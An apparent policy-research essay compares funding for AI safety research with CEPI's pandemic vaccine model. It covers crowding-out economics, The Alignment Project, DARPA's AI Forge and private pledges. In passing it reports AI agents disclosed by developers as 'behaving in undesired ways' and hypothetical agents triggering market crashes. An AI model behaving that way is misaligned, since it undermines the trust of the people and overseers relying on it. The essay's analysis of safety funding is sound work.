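The foundations have continued to pay, with Wellcome and the Gates Foundation each pledging another $150 million in January 2022. CEPI needs $3.6 billion for its 2027–2031 plan, and Devex reported that CEPI had secured $1.1 billion from early German pledges and money carried over from earlier philanthropic funding. In September 2026 Britain promised up to £100 million (about $134 million) and Norway promised one billion kroner, the same amount in kroner as in 2017 but now worth only $106 million. The European Commission had already committed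 up to €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, according to WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026).

Governments do not control CEPI. Its *Articles of Association* (2025) make it an independent nonprofit under Norwegian law, with twelve voting board members. Contributors to its general fund sit on an Investors Council, which elects four of the twelve, three to represent governments and international organisations and one to represent foundations and other nonprofits. CEPI announced that this last seat passed in 2026 from a Wellcome director to one from the Gates Foundation. The board itself elects the other eight, who serve as individuals.

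Under terms of reference that CEPI (2026) approved in March, a committee can authorise investments of up to $50 million. Investments above $100 million need the consent of the Investors Council as well as the board. CEPI's articles also limit it to diseases "for which there is market failure or no commercial market exists", so it should not be paying for vaccines that companies would develop anyway.

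### The vaccine that CEPI did not have

A fund does not guarantee a vaccine. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus, one of the rarer causes of Ebola, in 2007, and it caused another outbreak in 2012. It still had no licensed vaccine when health authorities declared the current outbreak in Congo in May 2026. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reports 10,668 confirmed cases and 5,198 deaths by 3 November. Testing of the first vaccine designed for the virus began in Congo at the end of November.

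In The Standard's *Race Against Ebola*, Gavi says manufacturers held back because they could not be certain of demand. This explains the companies' behavior well, but CEPI exists to solve that problem, and at its launch it said it would look into supporting vaccines against several strains of Ebola.

Leonie Mayer, a vaccine researcher in Hamburg, also points out in DW's *Ebola* that funders and scientists cannot prepare for every pathogen. She says many researchers expected the Sudan strain to return first, so vaccines against it are further along. In allAfrica's *Why Africa Is Without a Vaccine for the Latest Ebola Strain*, Jean Kaseya, who heads the African Union's public health agency, blames international partners, who he says saw Bundibugyo as an African problem and "were not interested". These accounts could both be true, since a fund with a limited budget has to guess which disease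 will come next, and the interests of the people paying may influence the guess.

CEPI is now backing five Bundibugyo candidates. More generally, research funding has fallen for most of the diseases that could cause a pandemic and relies heavily on the US government, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026). The report tracks progress towards having vaccines and treatments ready within 100 days of a new threat. Governments recognised that pandemic vaccines lacked a market and set up a fund for them, but they have not reliably filled the gap.

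### Safety research that pays for itself

An AI developer can sell its models without waiting for an outbreak, and customers soon notice when a model ignores instructions or makes things up. Research that fixes these faults therefore improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so the result was commercially useful as well as relevant to safety.

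Liability also gives businesses a reason to pay for safer AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but a business whose chatbot serves millions of people will want one that makes fewer mistakes, and may pay its supplier more for it. Developers can be sued too, and they have an interest in stopping thieves from copying their models.

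Fear of liability works less well for the worst harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and would do $1 trillion of damage, preventing it is worth $1 billion to the world. A company worth $100 billion would lose at most its full value, so preventing the accident is worth only $100 million to its owners. It may be worth even less if victims would struggle to prove whose model was responsible.

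Developers get little of the benefit from some safety research, such as independent testing, even when it succeeds. A company needs to test its own models to fix them, but an outside test mostly informs customers, regulators and the public. If a bad result delays a launch, the company could be better off without the test. Vaccines rarely have this problem, since a firm doesn't usually lose money when its vaccine works.

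Tools for verifying agreements are AI safety's closest parallel to pandemic vaccines. If governments ever agree to limit how companies train certain models, they will need ways to check compliance. These tools could take years to develop, and they have few buyers until there is an agreement. Like an outbreak, an agreement may never come, but if it does, governments will need the tools at once.

Shared testing methods and basic theory can be useful without any such event, but rivals can benefit from them without helping to pay for them. A developer could keep its results secret and gain an advantage, but other companies' models would then be no safer. Theory may also take many years to produce anything a company can use.

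It is hard to predict which research will be profitable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training from human feedback in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. Someone judging at the time which safety research would pay for itself could easily have been wrong about this method.

### Two projects with the same cost

Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on either of two projects, each with a 50% chance of success. The first would make its AI agents less likely to make mistakes when handling customers' accounts. If it works, the developer gains $80 million from extra sales and saves $10 million in compensation for mistakes. The second would let outsiders check how much computing power a developer had used to train a model. If it works, it would be worth $500 million to the world, mainly because it would make agreements between governments easier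 to enforce, but the developer that funded it would receive only $10 million of this.

| | Reliable agents | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20m | $20m |
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% |
| Developer's gain if it works | $90m | $10m |
| Everyone else's gain if it works | $100m | $490m |
| Developer's expected profit after costs | $25m | –$15m |
| Expected benefit to the world after costs | $75m | $230m |

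The developer funds the reliability project, which is good for everyone, and turns down the verification project, which would have been worth about three times as much to the world. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The developer chooses mainly based on how much of the benefit it can keep, so a more valuable verification method would not change its decision unless it kept some of the extra value.

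A government could change the decision without paying for the research. If it barred companies from selling models without this kind of check, a working method might be worth $60 million to the developer. The expected profit would then be $10 million, so the project would go ahead. The rule would create demand where there was none, as an advance purchase agreement does.

Several developers could also share the cost. If five developers would each gain $10 million from a working method, each could pay $4 million of the project's $20 million cost for an expected gain of $5 million. But if one stays out, the other four have to pay $5 million each and can expect no net gain, so the project depends on all five joining. An industry fund might therefore support some shared methods, though it would have trouble funding expensive ones or research that mainly helps people outside the industry.

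### How far the contrast holds

Safety research that improves a product differs sharply from pandemic vaccine development. AI developers already have customers and would probably pay for much of this research even if every foundation and government stopped funding it. A public fund with CEPI's rule about commercial markets would have to exclude it. The same rule would allow funding for research on verification, independent tests and much basic theory, where a developer's position is similar to that of a vaccine firm before an outbreak.

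Interpretability falls in between. It could help a company fix faults that customers complain about, but it could also help outsiders judge whether a model is safe. Developers do publish some work that their rivals can use. This may help them recruit researchers or persuade regulators to trust them, and some of their leaders may think the work is important. Commercial incentives are therefore only a rough guide to what developers fund, and their publications are better evidence.

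A public buyer would find AI safety harder to pay for than vaccines. An advance purchase agreement can make payment depend on a regulator's approval, because regulators have established ways of deciding whether a vaccine works. No comparable test exists for whether an alignment method will still work on a much more capable model. Verification tools might suit advance purchase better, since a buyer could hire a team to try to cheat them and pay only if the team failed. For most other research, a fund would probably have to give grants and accept that some will produce nothing.

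Companies' commercial incentives cannot explain why governments have pooled so little money for AI safety research that companies have no commercial reason to fund. Philanthropy might be part of the explanation, because foundations pay for some of this research. But the Gates Foundation and Wellcome put $200 million into epidemic vaccines, and Norway, Japan and Germany still joined CEPI. It is harder to know whether those governments would have given more without the foundations, or nothing at all.

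## Does private funding make governments spend less?

Governments often cut their own spending on something when someone else starts to pay for it. In studies of American public colleges and of health aid to poorer countries, the estimated cut ranged from 43 cents to $1.14 for each dollar of outside money. But where health aid went to charities and other bodies outside the government, governments spent more of their own money.

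Economists developed the theory of crowding out mostly for cases where donors give less to a cause because the government has begun to fund it. The same reasoning applies to a government responding to donors, with one important change.

### Why one contribution can replace another

*The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income* (Warr 1983) models people who divide their incomes between things for themselves and a single public good. Each person cares how much of the good there is but not who pays for it. Warr proved that moving income from one contributor to another doesn't change the total supply of the good, even if one of them values it much more than the other.

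Suppose two foundations, Ash and Birch, have $60 million each to divide between medical research and causes of their own. Each wants to maximise the money it keeps for its own causes multiplied by the total the two give to research. If Ash has *y*, gives *g* and expects Birch to give *h*, it maximises (*y* − *g*)(*g* + *h*). It does best by giving until the amount it keeps equals the research total. Birch does the same, so each keeps $40 million and gives $20 million, and research gets $40 million.

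If $10 million moves from Ash to Birch, Ash has $50 million and gives $10 million, while Birch has $70 million and gives $30 million. Both still keep $40 million, and research still gets $40 million. This happens because each contributor's spending on itself depends only on prices and the total supply of the public good. When Warr added up everyone's budgets, individual incomes dropped out, leaving only total income.

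If $30 million moves instead, Ash is left with $30 million and gives nothing. Birch has $90 million and gives half, so research gets $45 million. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed that small redistributions among contributors don't change the total, but larger ones do, because they change who contributes.

Taxes work the same way. If a government takes $10 million from each foundation and spends it on research, each foundation gives $10 million less. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, also credit Warr with this dollar-for-dollar result, and explain that it fails once the tax exceeds what someone was giving voluntarily. A tax of $30 million on each foundation would put $60 million into research. The foundations could not offset all of it, because they had been giving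 only $20 million each.

### New private money

We can see how a government responds to donors if we replace Ash with a government that has $60 million to divide between research and everything else. If Birch's investments then rise in value by $30 million, Birch raises its gift from $20 million to $40 million, the government cuts its payment from $20 million to $10 million, and research gets $50 million instead of $40 million.

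Each extra private dollar has replaced only 50 cents of public money. Warr's result, in which it would replace a whole dollar, applies when money moves from one contributor to another. Here Birch's money is new, and the government is no poorer than before.

The size of the cut depends on what the government would do with extra revenue. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) reviews a version of the model in which a contributor adds what others give to its own wealth, then decides how much of the good it wants. A dollar from a donor therefore has the same effect on a government's decision as a dollar of extra tax revenue. The government in the example would want 50 cents of each extra dollar to go to research, so for each dollar donated, it moves 50 cents of its own research funding to other uses, and total research funding rises by 50 cents.

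Governments have many other uses for money, so a finance ministry with an extra dollar would probably put less than a cent of it into any one field of research. By the same logic, if a donor gave that field a dollar, the ministry would cut its own funding for the field by more than 99 cents. The theory therefore predicts almost complete crowding out for a small item in a large budget.

This prediction assumes that the donor and the government are paying for the same good. Warr noted that his proof does not extend directly to cases where people contribute to two or more goods. The prediction also assumes that the government is already paying something, since it can't cut a contribution of zero, that it knows what donors spend, and that it doesn't care who pays.

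Andreoni questioned the last of these. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990), he pointed out that people also give out of guilt, sympathy, social pressure or a desire for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given. Someone else's gift does not provide that satisfaction, so he concluded that donors do not cut their own gifts by the full amount and crowding out is incomplete. He found that this fits people's actual giving better than the assumption that they care only about the total. In a later overview, *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, Andreoni (2019) says that the basic crowding-out hypothesis does not hold under more realistic theory.

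Governments care who pays because ministers like to announce national programmes, and officials may want experts on the public payroll whom they can call in an emergency.

### A government with a fixed target

In a simpler version, a government wants 100 units of research in total and doesn't care who pays for them. If private funders pay for 30 units, the government pays for 70. If they pay for 60, it pays for 40, so each private unit replaces a public one.

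Now suppose only 30% of the private work serves the government's purpose, perhaps because private funders study problems that matter mainly to them or keep their results secret. Their 60 units then count as 18, so the government still pays for 82.

| Private supply | Government pays if all of it is useful | Government pays if 30% of it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 70 | 91 |
| 60 | 40 | 82 |
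| 100 | 0 | 70 |

The government's payment is the target minus the useful part of the private supply, and it cannot fall below zero. The rate of crowding out therefore equals the useful share of private work, so when 30% is useful, each private dollar reduces public spending by 30 cents. Adding private and public spending together can overstate how much useful research there is. At that same share, 60 private units and 82 public ones add up to 142, but the government gets only the 100 useful units it wanted.

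Real governments seldom have a fixed target. Suppose the target one year is 100 units and private funders supply 30 useful units, so the government pays for 70. Private research might then uncover a problem nobody had noticed and convince the government that it needs 130. If private funders supply 60 useful units the next year, the government still pays for 70. Someone comparing the two years would see no crowding out, even though the government pays for 60 fewer units than it would if it had to meet the new target alone. Reassuring results could instead lower the target.

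The example also leaves out prices. If private funders compete for the same few researchers, salaries go up and the government's 40 units may cost as much as 60 did before. If private funders train new researchers, the price may fall. The government might also insist on some capacity of its own. If it wants to pay for at least 50 units, 60 useful private units reduce the number it funds to 50 instead of 40, and the total is 110.

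A total also doesn't show who gets the money. *Replacing state appropriations with alternative revenue sources* (2008) used data on American public colleges from 1994 to 2004 and found that relying on donations in place of state money substantially widened the gaps in resources between colleges. A state's colleges could therefore have the same total income as before while some of them became poorer.

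The example also assumes that private funders won't change their minds. If they withdraw their 60 units, the government suddenly has to increase its payment from 40 to 100. It may have the money, but it may no longer have the staff or institutions to spend it well.

### Gifts to American public colleges

Public colleges are a convenient place to look for crowding out because they receive both annual state funding and private donations. In *Does the Government Free Ride?*, Becker and Lindsay (1994) asked whether governments respond to such gifts by paying less, and other economists have since studied the question.

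*Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* (2012) used data tracking more than 1,000 public colleges and universities over time to estimate that each dollar of private giving displaced 83 cents of state funding. The study compares this with 45 cents in the 1960s and $1.07 in the 1980s.

Telling cause from effect is difficult in this kind of study. If a state cuts a college's budget, the college may appeal for donations, and gifts would then rise without having caused the cut. A college with a growing reputation may also attract more state money and more gifts, which would hide any crowding out. *Replacing state appropriations with alternative revenue sources* found that colleges with relatively low state funding raised slightly less in gifts, which is weak evidence against the idea that budget cuts lead to successful appeals.

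One way around the problem is to use an instrumental variable, something that changes how much a college receives in gifts but has no other connection with its state funding. An unexpected bequest might come close, since the date of a graduate's death is unrelated to the state budget. *Private giving crowding government funding in public higher education* used an instrumental variable and estimated that each dollar of gifts reduced state funding by 43 cents, about half the 83-cent estimate. The estimate for doctoral universities was also 43 cents.

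In all the estimates, states pay less when donors give more, but the size of the reduction varies too much to apply any one number to another field. Colleges are also a case where one would expect a lot of crowding out, because a gift often pays for teaching or buildings that the state would otherwise fund, and legislators can see in the college's accounts how much it received.

### Health aid and health budgets

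*Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. The outside money was health aid, much of it from foreign governments and international funds. The paper also counted grants from the Gates Foundation, which funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

Lu and colleagues took each government's total health spending, subtracted the aid it had received, and treated the rest as spending from the country's own resources. They estimated how this domestic spending varied with aid, controlling for national income, the size of government, HIV prevalence and debt relief. For each dollar of aid to the government, domestic health spending was 43 cents to $1.14 lower.

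"Lower" here means lower than it would otherwise have been. Across all developing countries, domestic public spending on health roughly doubled over the period, but that growth does not rule out crowding out, because spending could have grown more without outside money.

The cut doesn't necessarily harm people's health, because a finance ministry that receives a grant for clinics might move its own money to clean water, which also prevents disease. Lu and colleagues recommended tracking government spending on health and in other health-related sectors. They also warned that programmes relying on aid would be hard to continue if donors left and the government had not kept up its own spending.

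The data were poor. Lu and colleagues discarded many of the World Health Organization's (WHO) figures because the WHO had estimated them. This left 35% of the values missing, and 44% for low-income countries, which they filled in with statistical estimates. For the figures that countries had reported, the correlation between the WHO's data and the International Monetary Fund's was only 0.65, although both were supposed to measure the same spending.

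Subtracting aid from total spending can also create the appearance of crowding out. Suppose a government's accounts show $100 million of health spending, including $20 million of aid, but donors report having given $30 million. Subtracting the donors' figure gives domestic spending of $70 million, when it was really $80 million. If donors' reports overstate aid in this way, countries with more reported aid will appear to spend less of their own money, even if no government has cut anything. Lu and colleagues used a statistical method intended to correct for this, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions.

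Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid disputed the finding in a 2012 reanalysis. Many values are missing and the two main datasets disagree substantially, so the result is less secure than it looks from the number of countries covered. The highest estimate is especially hard to explain because it implies that governments cut their own spending by more than they received.

Aid to charities and other bodies outside the government had the opposite association, with governments spending more of their own money on health where there was more of this aid. The result held when Lu and colleagues tried other models and groups of countries. One possible reason is that a finance ministry can't redirect money it never receives. A charity's clinic may also need public hospitals to take its sickest patients, or nurses trained at public expense. But donors may have preferred to work in countries where governments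 were already expanding their health services, in which case the aid did not cause the extra spending. Lu and colleagues recommended a careful look at the risks and benefits of funding these bodies, rather than a general move towards it.

Debt relief had no detectable effect on domestic health spending, although it left governments with more money and some relief schemes required them to spend more on services for the poor. This is a little surprising under the simplest theory, in which governments respond to all extra resources alike. It suggests that the form in which governments receive money can affect their spending as much as the amount does.

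### What decides the outcome

How much public spending private money displaces depends first on how similar the private work is to what the government would have funded. In the fixed-target example, 60 private units replaced either 60 public units or only 18, depending on this similarity. It is hard to measure because projects with the same title can produce quite different things. For AI safety, it would require checking whether private funders pay for work that governments would otherwise have bought, and whether governments can use the results.

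Crowding out also depends on how much private work officials believe is being done. If private funders supply 30 useful units but officials believe they supply 60, the government pays for 40 of the 100 it wants and ends up with 70. If officials know nothing about the private work, they pay for all 100 and nothing is crowded out. Barbieri and Malueg studied a more general version in which contributors do not know one another's incomes, and found that crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Frontier developers do not publish their total spending on safety research, so what officials believed about it may be more informative than any estimate of the true figure.

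Private funders can also bring in public money by making their own funding conditional on a government contribution. Suppose a project costs $30 million and would be worth $20 million to a government, so the government won't pay for it alone. If a foundation pays the full cost, the government contributes nothing. If the foundation instead offers $15 million on condition that the government pays the other $15 million, the government should accept, because it would get a $20 million benefit for $15 million.

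The same offer would have crowded out public money if the project had been worth $40 million to the government. The government would have paid the full $30 million alone, so the foundation's offer would have saved it $15 million. An offer can also fail if the government doesn't take the condition seriously, because it has good reason to wait if it expects the foundation to end up paying for everything.

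Economic theory does not settle how well such offers work. A matching offer is a kind of subsidy, and Andreoni and Bergstrom compared three models in which a government subsidises private gifts towards a public good or provides the good itself. In one, a higher subsidy always increases the total supply of the good. In the other two, contributors cancel out small government interventions by changing their own gifts. Andreoni and Bergstrom favoured the first model and argued that a government could raise the total if it wanted to.

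Matching has had some success in university research. Inside Higher Ed reported on a government programme that matched eligible private gifts to universities with public money. Universities in the programme received 37.2% more in private gifts each year than those outside it, a difference of about $6.7 million. These figures don't show whether total government spending rose, because a government could pay for a matching scheme by cutting its ordinary grants to the same universities.

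For AI safety, it is therefore worth checking whether private funders required governments to contribute and whether those governments had already planned to pay.

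## Have governments held back because others pay?

Private money probably isn't the main reason governments have pooled so little money for AI safety research. They weren't pooling any before the large private sums arrived, and a public body started the nearest thing to an international fund, then invited companies and foundations to join. Private spending seems to affect which research governments fund more than whether they fund any. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the amounts given by most contributors to that fund are unpublished.

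### What officials have said

The evidence below comes only from announcements, programme documents and news reports. None of them contains a statement by an official that a government was spending less, or staying out of a pooled fund, because companies and foundations were already paying. Such a statement would be the best proof, and a systematic search of budget papers, parliamentary answers and summit texts might find one.

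Government announcements are poor evidence of whether governments have held back, because a minister launching a fund has no reason to explain why it isn't bigger, and a government that contributes nothing has nothing to announce. They are more useful for learning why governments say they pay. When AISI launched The Alignment Project in July 2025, the UK government argued that a lack of trust was one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and that solving alignment would remove it and maintain Britain's "competitive edge". The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from February 2026, again connects the research with trust and adoption. In it, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, calls the two companies' support "invaluable in continuing to progress this effort". Ministers tend to thank all donors like this, so the remark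 is only weak evidence that the government was counting on the companies' money.

DARPA, an American agency, has come closer to citing private spending as a reason. Its *AI Forge* (2026), which introduces a joint programme with the National Science Foundation, argues that many important national security problems remain underexplored "because they lack immediate commercial applications". In a report published the same month, DARPA (2026) adds that AI Forge will complement commercial efforts "rather than duplicating" them.

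DARPA was explaining what AI Forge would study, not how much it would spend. Its explanation is still consistent with one form of crowding out, in which an agency moves money away from problems that developers already work on. Suppose an agency plans to spend $10 million of its $30 million AI safety budget on stopping people from tricking chatbots into giving dangerous advice. It then learns that developers already work hard on this, so it moves the $10 million to the safety of battlefield AI systems. Public funding for chatbot safety falls by $10 million, but total public funding for AI safety stays the same. The total would fall only if the finance ministry took the $10 million back, and nothing DARPA wrote suggests that this happened.

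DARPA also hopes that its early work will attract private money by making these topics less risky for frontier developers to invest in. It had not spent much on the programme by late August 2026. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's online forum, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

### What the rival explanations predict

Several other explanations could account for the small pools of public funding. They make different predictions about when governments pay and about countries that have no large AI developers or foundations of their own.

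| Explanation | When governments would pool more or less | Countries without large developers or foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Private funders already pay | Less as private money grows | Pool more if officials look at private money in their own country, but no more than others if they look at the world total |
| National competition | Less as rivalry grows, even while spending at home rises | Pool more, since they have no lead to protect |
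| Tight budgets | More or less in step with spending at home | No different from other countries with similar incomes |
| Security secrecy | Less as models become more dangerous, starting with the most sensitive research | Want to join, but countries with developers keep them out of sensitive work |
| Doubt about the risk | More after serious incidents, both in pools and at home | Pool as much as others that take the risk equally seriously |
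| No agreed body to hold the money | More soon after a suitable fund opens | Gain the most from a fund, since few could run a large programme alone |

Private money that arrived in 2026 cannot explain why governments stayed out of a pool in 2022. When Ho and colleagues surveyed international bodies in 2023, they found none that already did this research, and private funding was still small. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) estimated, as a rough minimum, that American foundations had granted just over $300 million to AI programmes of every kind between 2018 and 2023, or about $50 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit 20 times that yearly average to AI safety in one year.

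Private funding could since have become the reason governments don't pool their money, even though it wasn't the original one. In 2022 few ministers had any view on AI alignment, and by the time they did, private funders were paying for a lot of it.

The countries that have joined The Alignment Project are only a little more informative. Canada's safety institute backed it from the start and Australia's joined later. Neither country has a frontier developer on the scale of OpenAI, so their decisions fit several rows of the table. Most countries have neither a large developer nor a large AI safety foundation. If officials looked only at private money at home, these countries' governments should be the most eager to pool funds, but they are not among the backers.

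Perhaps officials look at total funding worldwide instead. That would explain why so many countries don't contribute, but so would ordinary free riding on other governments. A sudden fall in private giving would be a better test, because it would give a reason to pay more to governments that had been relying on private money, but not to those relying on Britain.

Tight budgets are not a convincing explanation for rich countries. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reported that the US government had found $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in fields from biotechnology to nuclear energy. Money was available for AI even though the same administration had cancelled or frozen thousands of research grants that it said did not match its priorities. The sums needed for a pool are also small by government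 standards. Norway's latest pledge to CEPI, about $106 million, is roughly three times the total funding of The Alignment Project.

*Doubt about the risk* doesn't fit Britain well either. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that scrutiny of AI safety grew after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases of AI agents behaving in undesired ways. If officials had been unsure about the risk and these incidents changed their minds, both spending at home and the pool should have grown, but only spending at home did. In October 2026 the Treasury promised AISI another £120 million, but by then AISI had said it was unlikely to repeat The Alignment Project that year.

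Secrecy probably explains why governments test dangerous capabilities separately. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* that the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards stripped back. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new safety process between the White House and AI companies are confidential. No government would want to share such material with every contributor to a fund. But The Alignment Project funds work in fields like mathematics and economics, much of which researchers would publish anyway, so secrecy is a weak reason for governments to stay out of the project.

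*National competition* fits the American evidence better. DARPA wants its research to support "American AI dominance", and the historian Patrick McCray told Riddle that the language of the Genesis Mission emphasises getting ahead much more than the post-war science programme that inspired it. The White House called for research on interpretability and control in July 2025. A week later, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes, Britain launched a fund for similar work. The two allies built separate programmes with much the same aim.

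Governments may also hold back because they want control over the institutions they fund. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants such close oversight of its own safety experts may not want to fund an international board that can outvote it.

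The *lack of an agreed body* is also a plausible explanation. Canada joined The Alignment Project at its launch and Australia within seven months, so some governments will contribute when there is a programme to join. But only three of the ten members of the network of safety institutes (Britain, Canada and Australia) are listed as backers. The others, including the United States, Japan and the EU, may regard the project as a British programme because a British government institute runs it. CEPI is an independent organisation whose contributors elect some of the board, and no AI safety fund offers governments that arrangement.

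Competition and the lack of a neutral body therefore explain more of the pattern than private money does, and governments may also be free riding on one another. These explanations can all be partly true, since a government that distrusts its rivals and sees no suitable fund will find it even easier not to contribute if a foundation is already paying.

### The Alignment Project

AISI opened The Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. The announcements contain very little about who paid the rest. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) gives one other figure, £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

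| Backers | Announced contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m |
| AWS | £5m in computing credits |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | no figure |
| British public bodies: AISI, the research funder UKRI, and ARIA | no figure |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR | no figure |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | no figure |
| Philanthropic and investment funds, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund | no figure |

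Public bodies supplied at most 79% of the £27 million pool, because £21.4 million remains after subtracting OpenAI's money. If the pool includes the AWS credits, the maximum falls to 61%. The true share could be far lower, because the table also lists at least four foundations and two of the world's richest technology companies without giving amounts.

The selection had two stages. Applicants had until 10 September 2025 to submit a short expression of interest, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 of these from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team strength and how actionable the results would be. The timetable gave each shortlisted team four weeks to improve its plans and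 budget with a sponsor from the programme. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

In February 2026 AISI announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. One project brings in economists from Yale and MIT to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A Stanford project is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the fund's advisory board.

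Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects). Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at that average would have cost about £18 million more. This suggests that a somewhat larger fund could have supported more worthwhile projects, though the £18 million doesn't measure the fund's shortfall, because reviewers may have rejected some of the 41 on merit.

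The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised a second round of Alignment Project grants for the summer of 2026. By 13 August, *The Alignment Project* instead carried a notice that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, but it describes the whole £27 million as awarded in the first round, so a second would have needed new money. The Alignment Project has so far been a single round of grants, whereas CEPI has raised money for successive multi-year plans.

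### Did companies replace the government's money?

The order of events suggests that public money attracted OpenAI's money. AISI had designed the programme, opened it to applicants and shortlisted the proposals before OpenAI joined. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its money would not "influence the existing process" and would pay for more of the projects that had passed AISI's checks. OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects at the average grant size. Joining was also much easier for OpenAI than starting its own fund, because AISI had already found the researchers and reviewed their plans.

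That covers only the last part of the money. Crowding out could have happened earlier, when officials were deciding how much Britain should put in. If they were prepared to spend £15 million, but cut the public share to £7 million after learning that companies and foundations would contribute £8 million, the fund would still open with £15 million and the private partners would have added nothing to the total. The published total would be the same if the government had planned to spend £7 million all along.

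Telling these two cases apart requires knowing Britain's contribution and what officials had proposed before the partners signed up. Early drafts of the budget would probably show which one applies.

By mid-August, neither the companies and foundations nor the government had paid for a second round, which gives some further evidence on this question. One would expect the private funders to have paid for one if ministers had been relying on them to finance the fund. If private money had been holding public money back, the government could have paid for a second round itself once the pool was empty. Perhaps the main limit was something else, such as staff.

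Rich private funders did not deter the Canadian and Australian institutes from contributing. Canada's institute backed the fund at its launch alongside Anthropic, AWS and Schmidt Sciences, and AISI later announced Australia's institute in the same group of new partners as OpenAI and Microsoft. The private money may even have reassured them, since a small contribution to a well-funded programme is less likely to be wasted.

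American agencies have shared costs with philanthropy too. In 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million in grants for safer AI systems under a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

### Public partners in private projects

A private funder can also take the lead. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. The fund will pay for research on what happens when many AI agents belonging to different people interact. For example, agents that behave well when tested alone could still set off a sudden crash when thousands of them trade in the same market. Researchers anywhere could apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, and the partners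 planned to name the winners in the autumn.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* says that market forces will deal with some of these problems and that the fund is for those that "fall through the gaps". This resembles CEPI's rule of paying only where there is no commercial market. The fund is also unlikely to be a case of private money crowding out government money, since ARIA, a government agency, chose to pay alongside a large company instead of leaving the work to it.

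ARIA's contribution may not be new public money, however. The agency was already running a programme called Scaling Trust on how AI agents can coordinate safely. If its share came from that programme's budget, the joint fund changed who received the money but not how much the British government spent. The partners have announced only the total, so the public share is also unknown here.

Nvidia's pledge in October 2026 is much larger. Nvidia values the computing power it will donate at $50 million a year for five years. Most is for British safety and security researchers in general, and some is for projects led by Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. Cloud companies in Britain will host it, but Nvidia had not yet chosen the providers or agreed the commercial terms. Some of the research will use Nvidia's own security software.

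The Treasury announced its £120 million top-up ten days after the pledge of $50 million a year. At face value, the pledge equals nearly two-thirds of AISI's planned annual budget, so a finance ministry looking for savings could have used it as an excuse to hold that budget down.

This is weak evidence against crowding out. The government and Nvidia may have negotiated for months, each knowing roughly what the other would offer, and the top-up might have been larger without the pledge. The two contributions also pay for different things. Researchers need both salaries and computing power to run experiments, so free computing makes each extra pound of salary more useful. Crowding out would show up in the government's plans to buy computing for safety researchers. If it dropped any such plans, Nvidia's donation would have replaced public money even though AISI's budget went up.

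Britain's position may explain why it has so many of these partnerships. CNA points out that Britain has no major AI developer, which is fair if London-based Google DeepMind is counted as part of an American company. Britain wants a leading role in evaluating AI instead. Private money gives a government with that ambition a reason to do more, because each new partner makes Britain look more like the natural home for the work. When Nvidia made its pledge, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it "a vote of confidence" and said AI safety would be central to Britain's G20 presidency.

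### From AISI to Resolution

Private funders can weaken a public programme by hiring the people who run it, even if its budget stays the same. Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was AISI's chief scientist when The Alignment Project opened. In 2026 he left to lead Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research.

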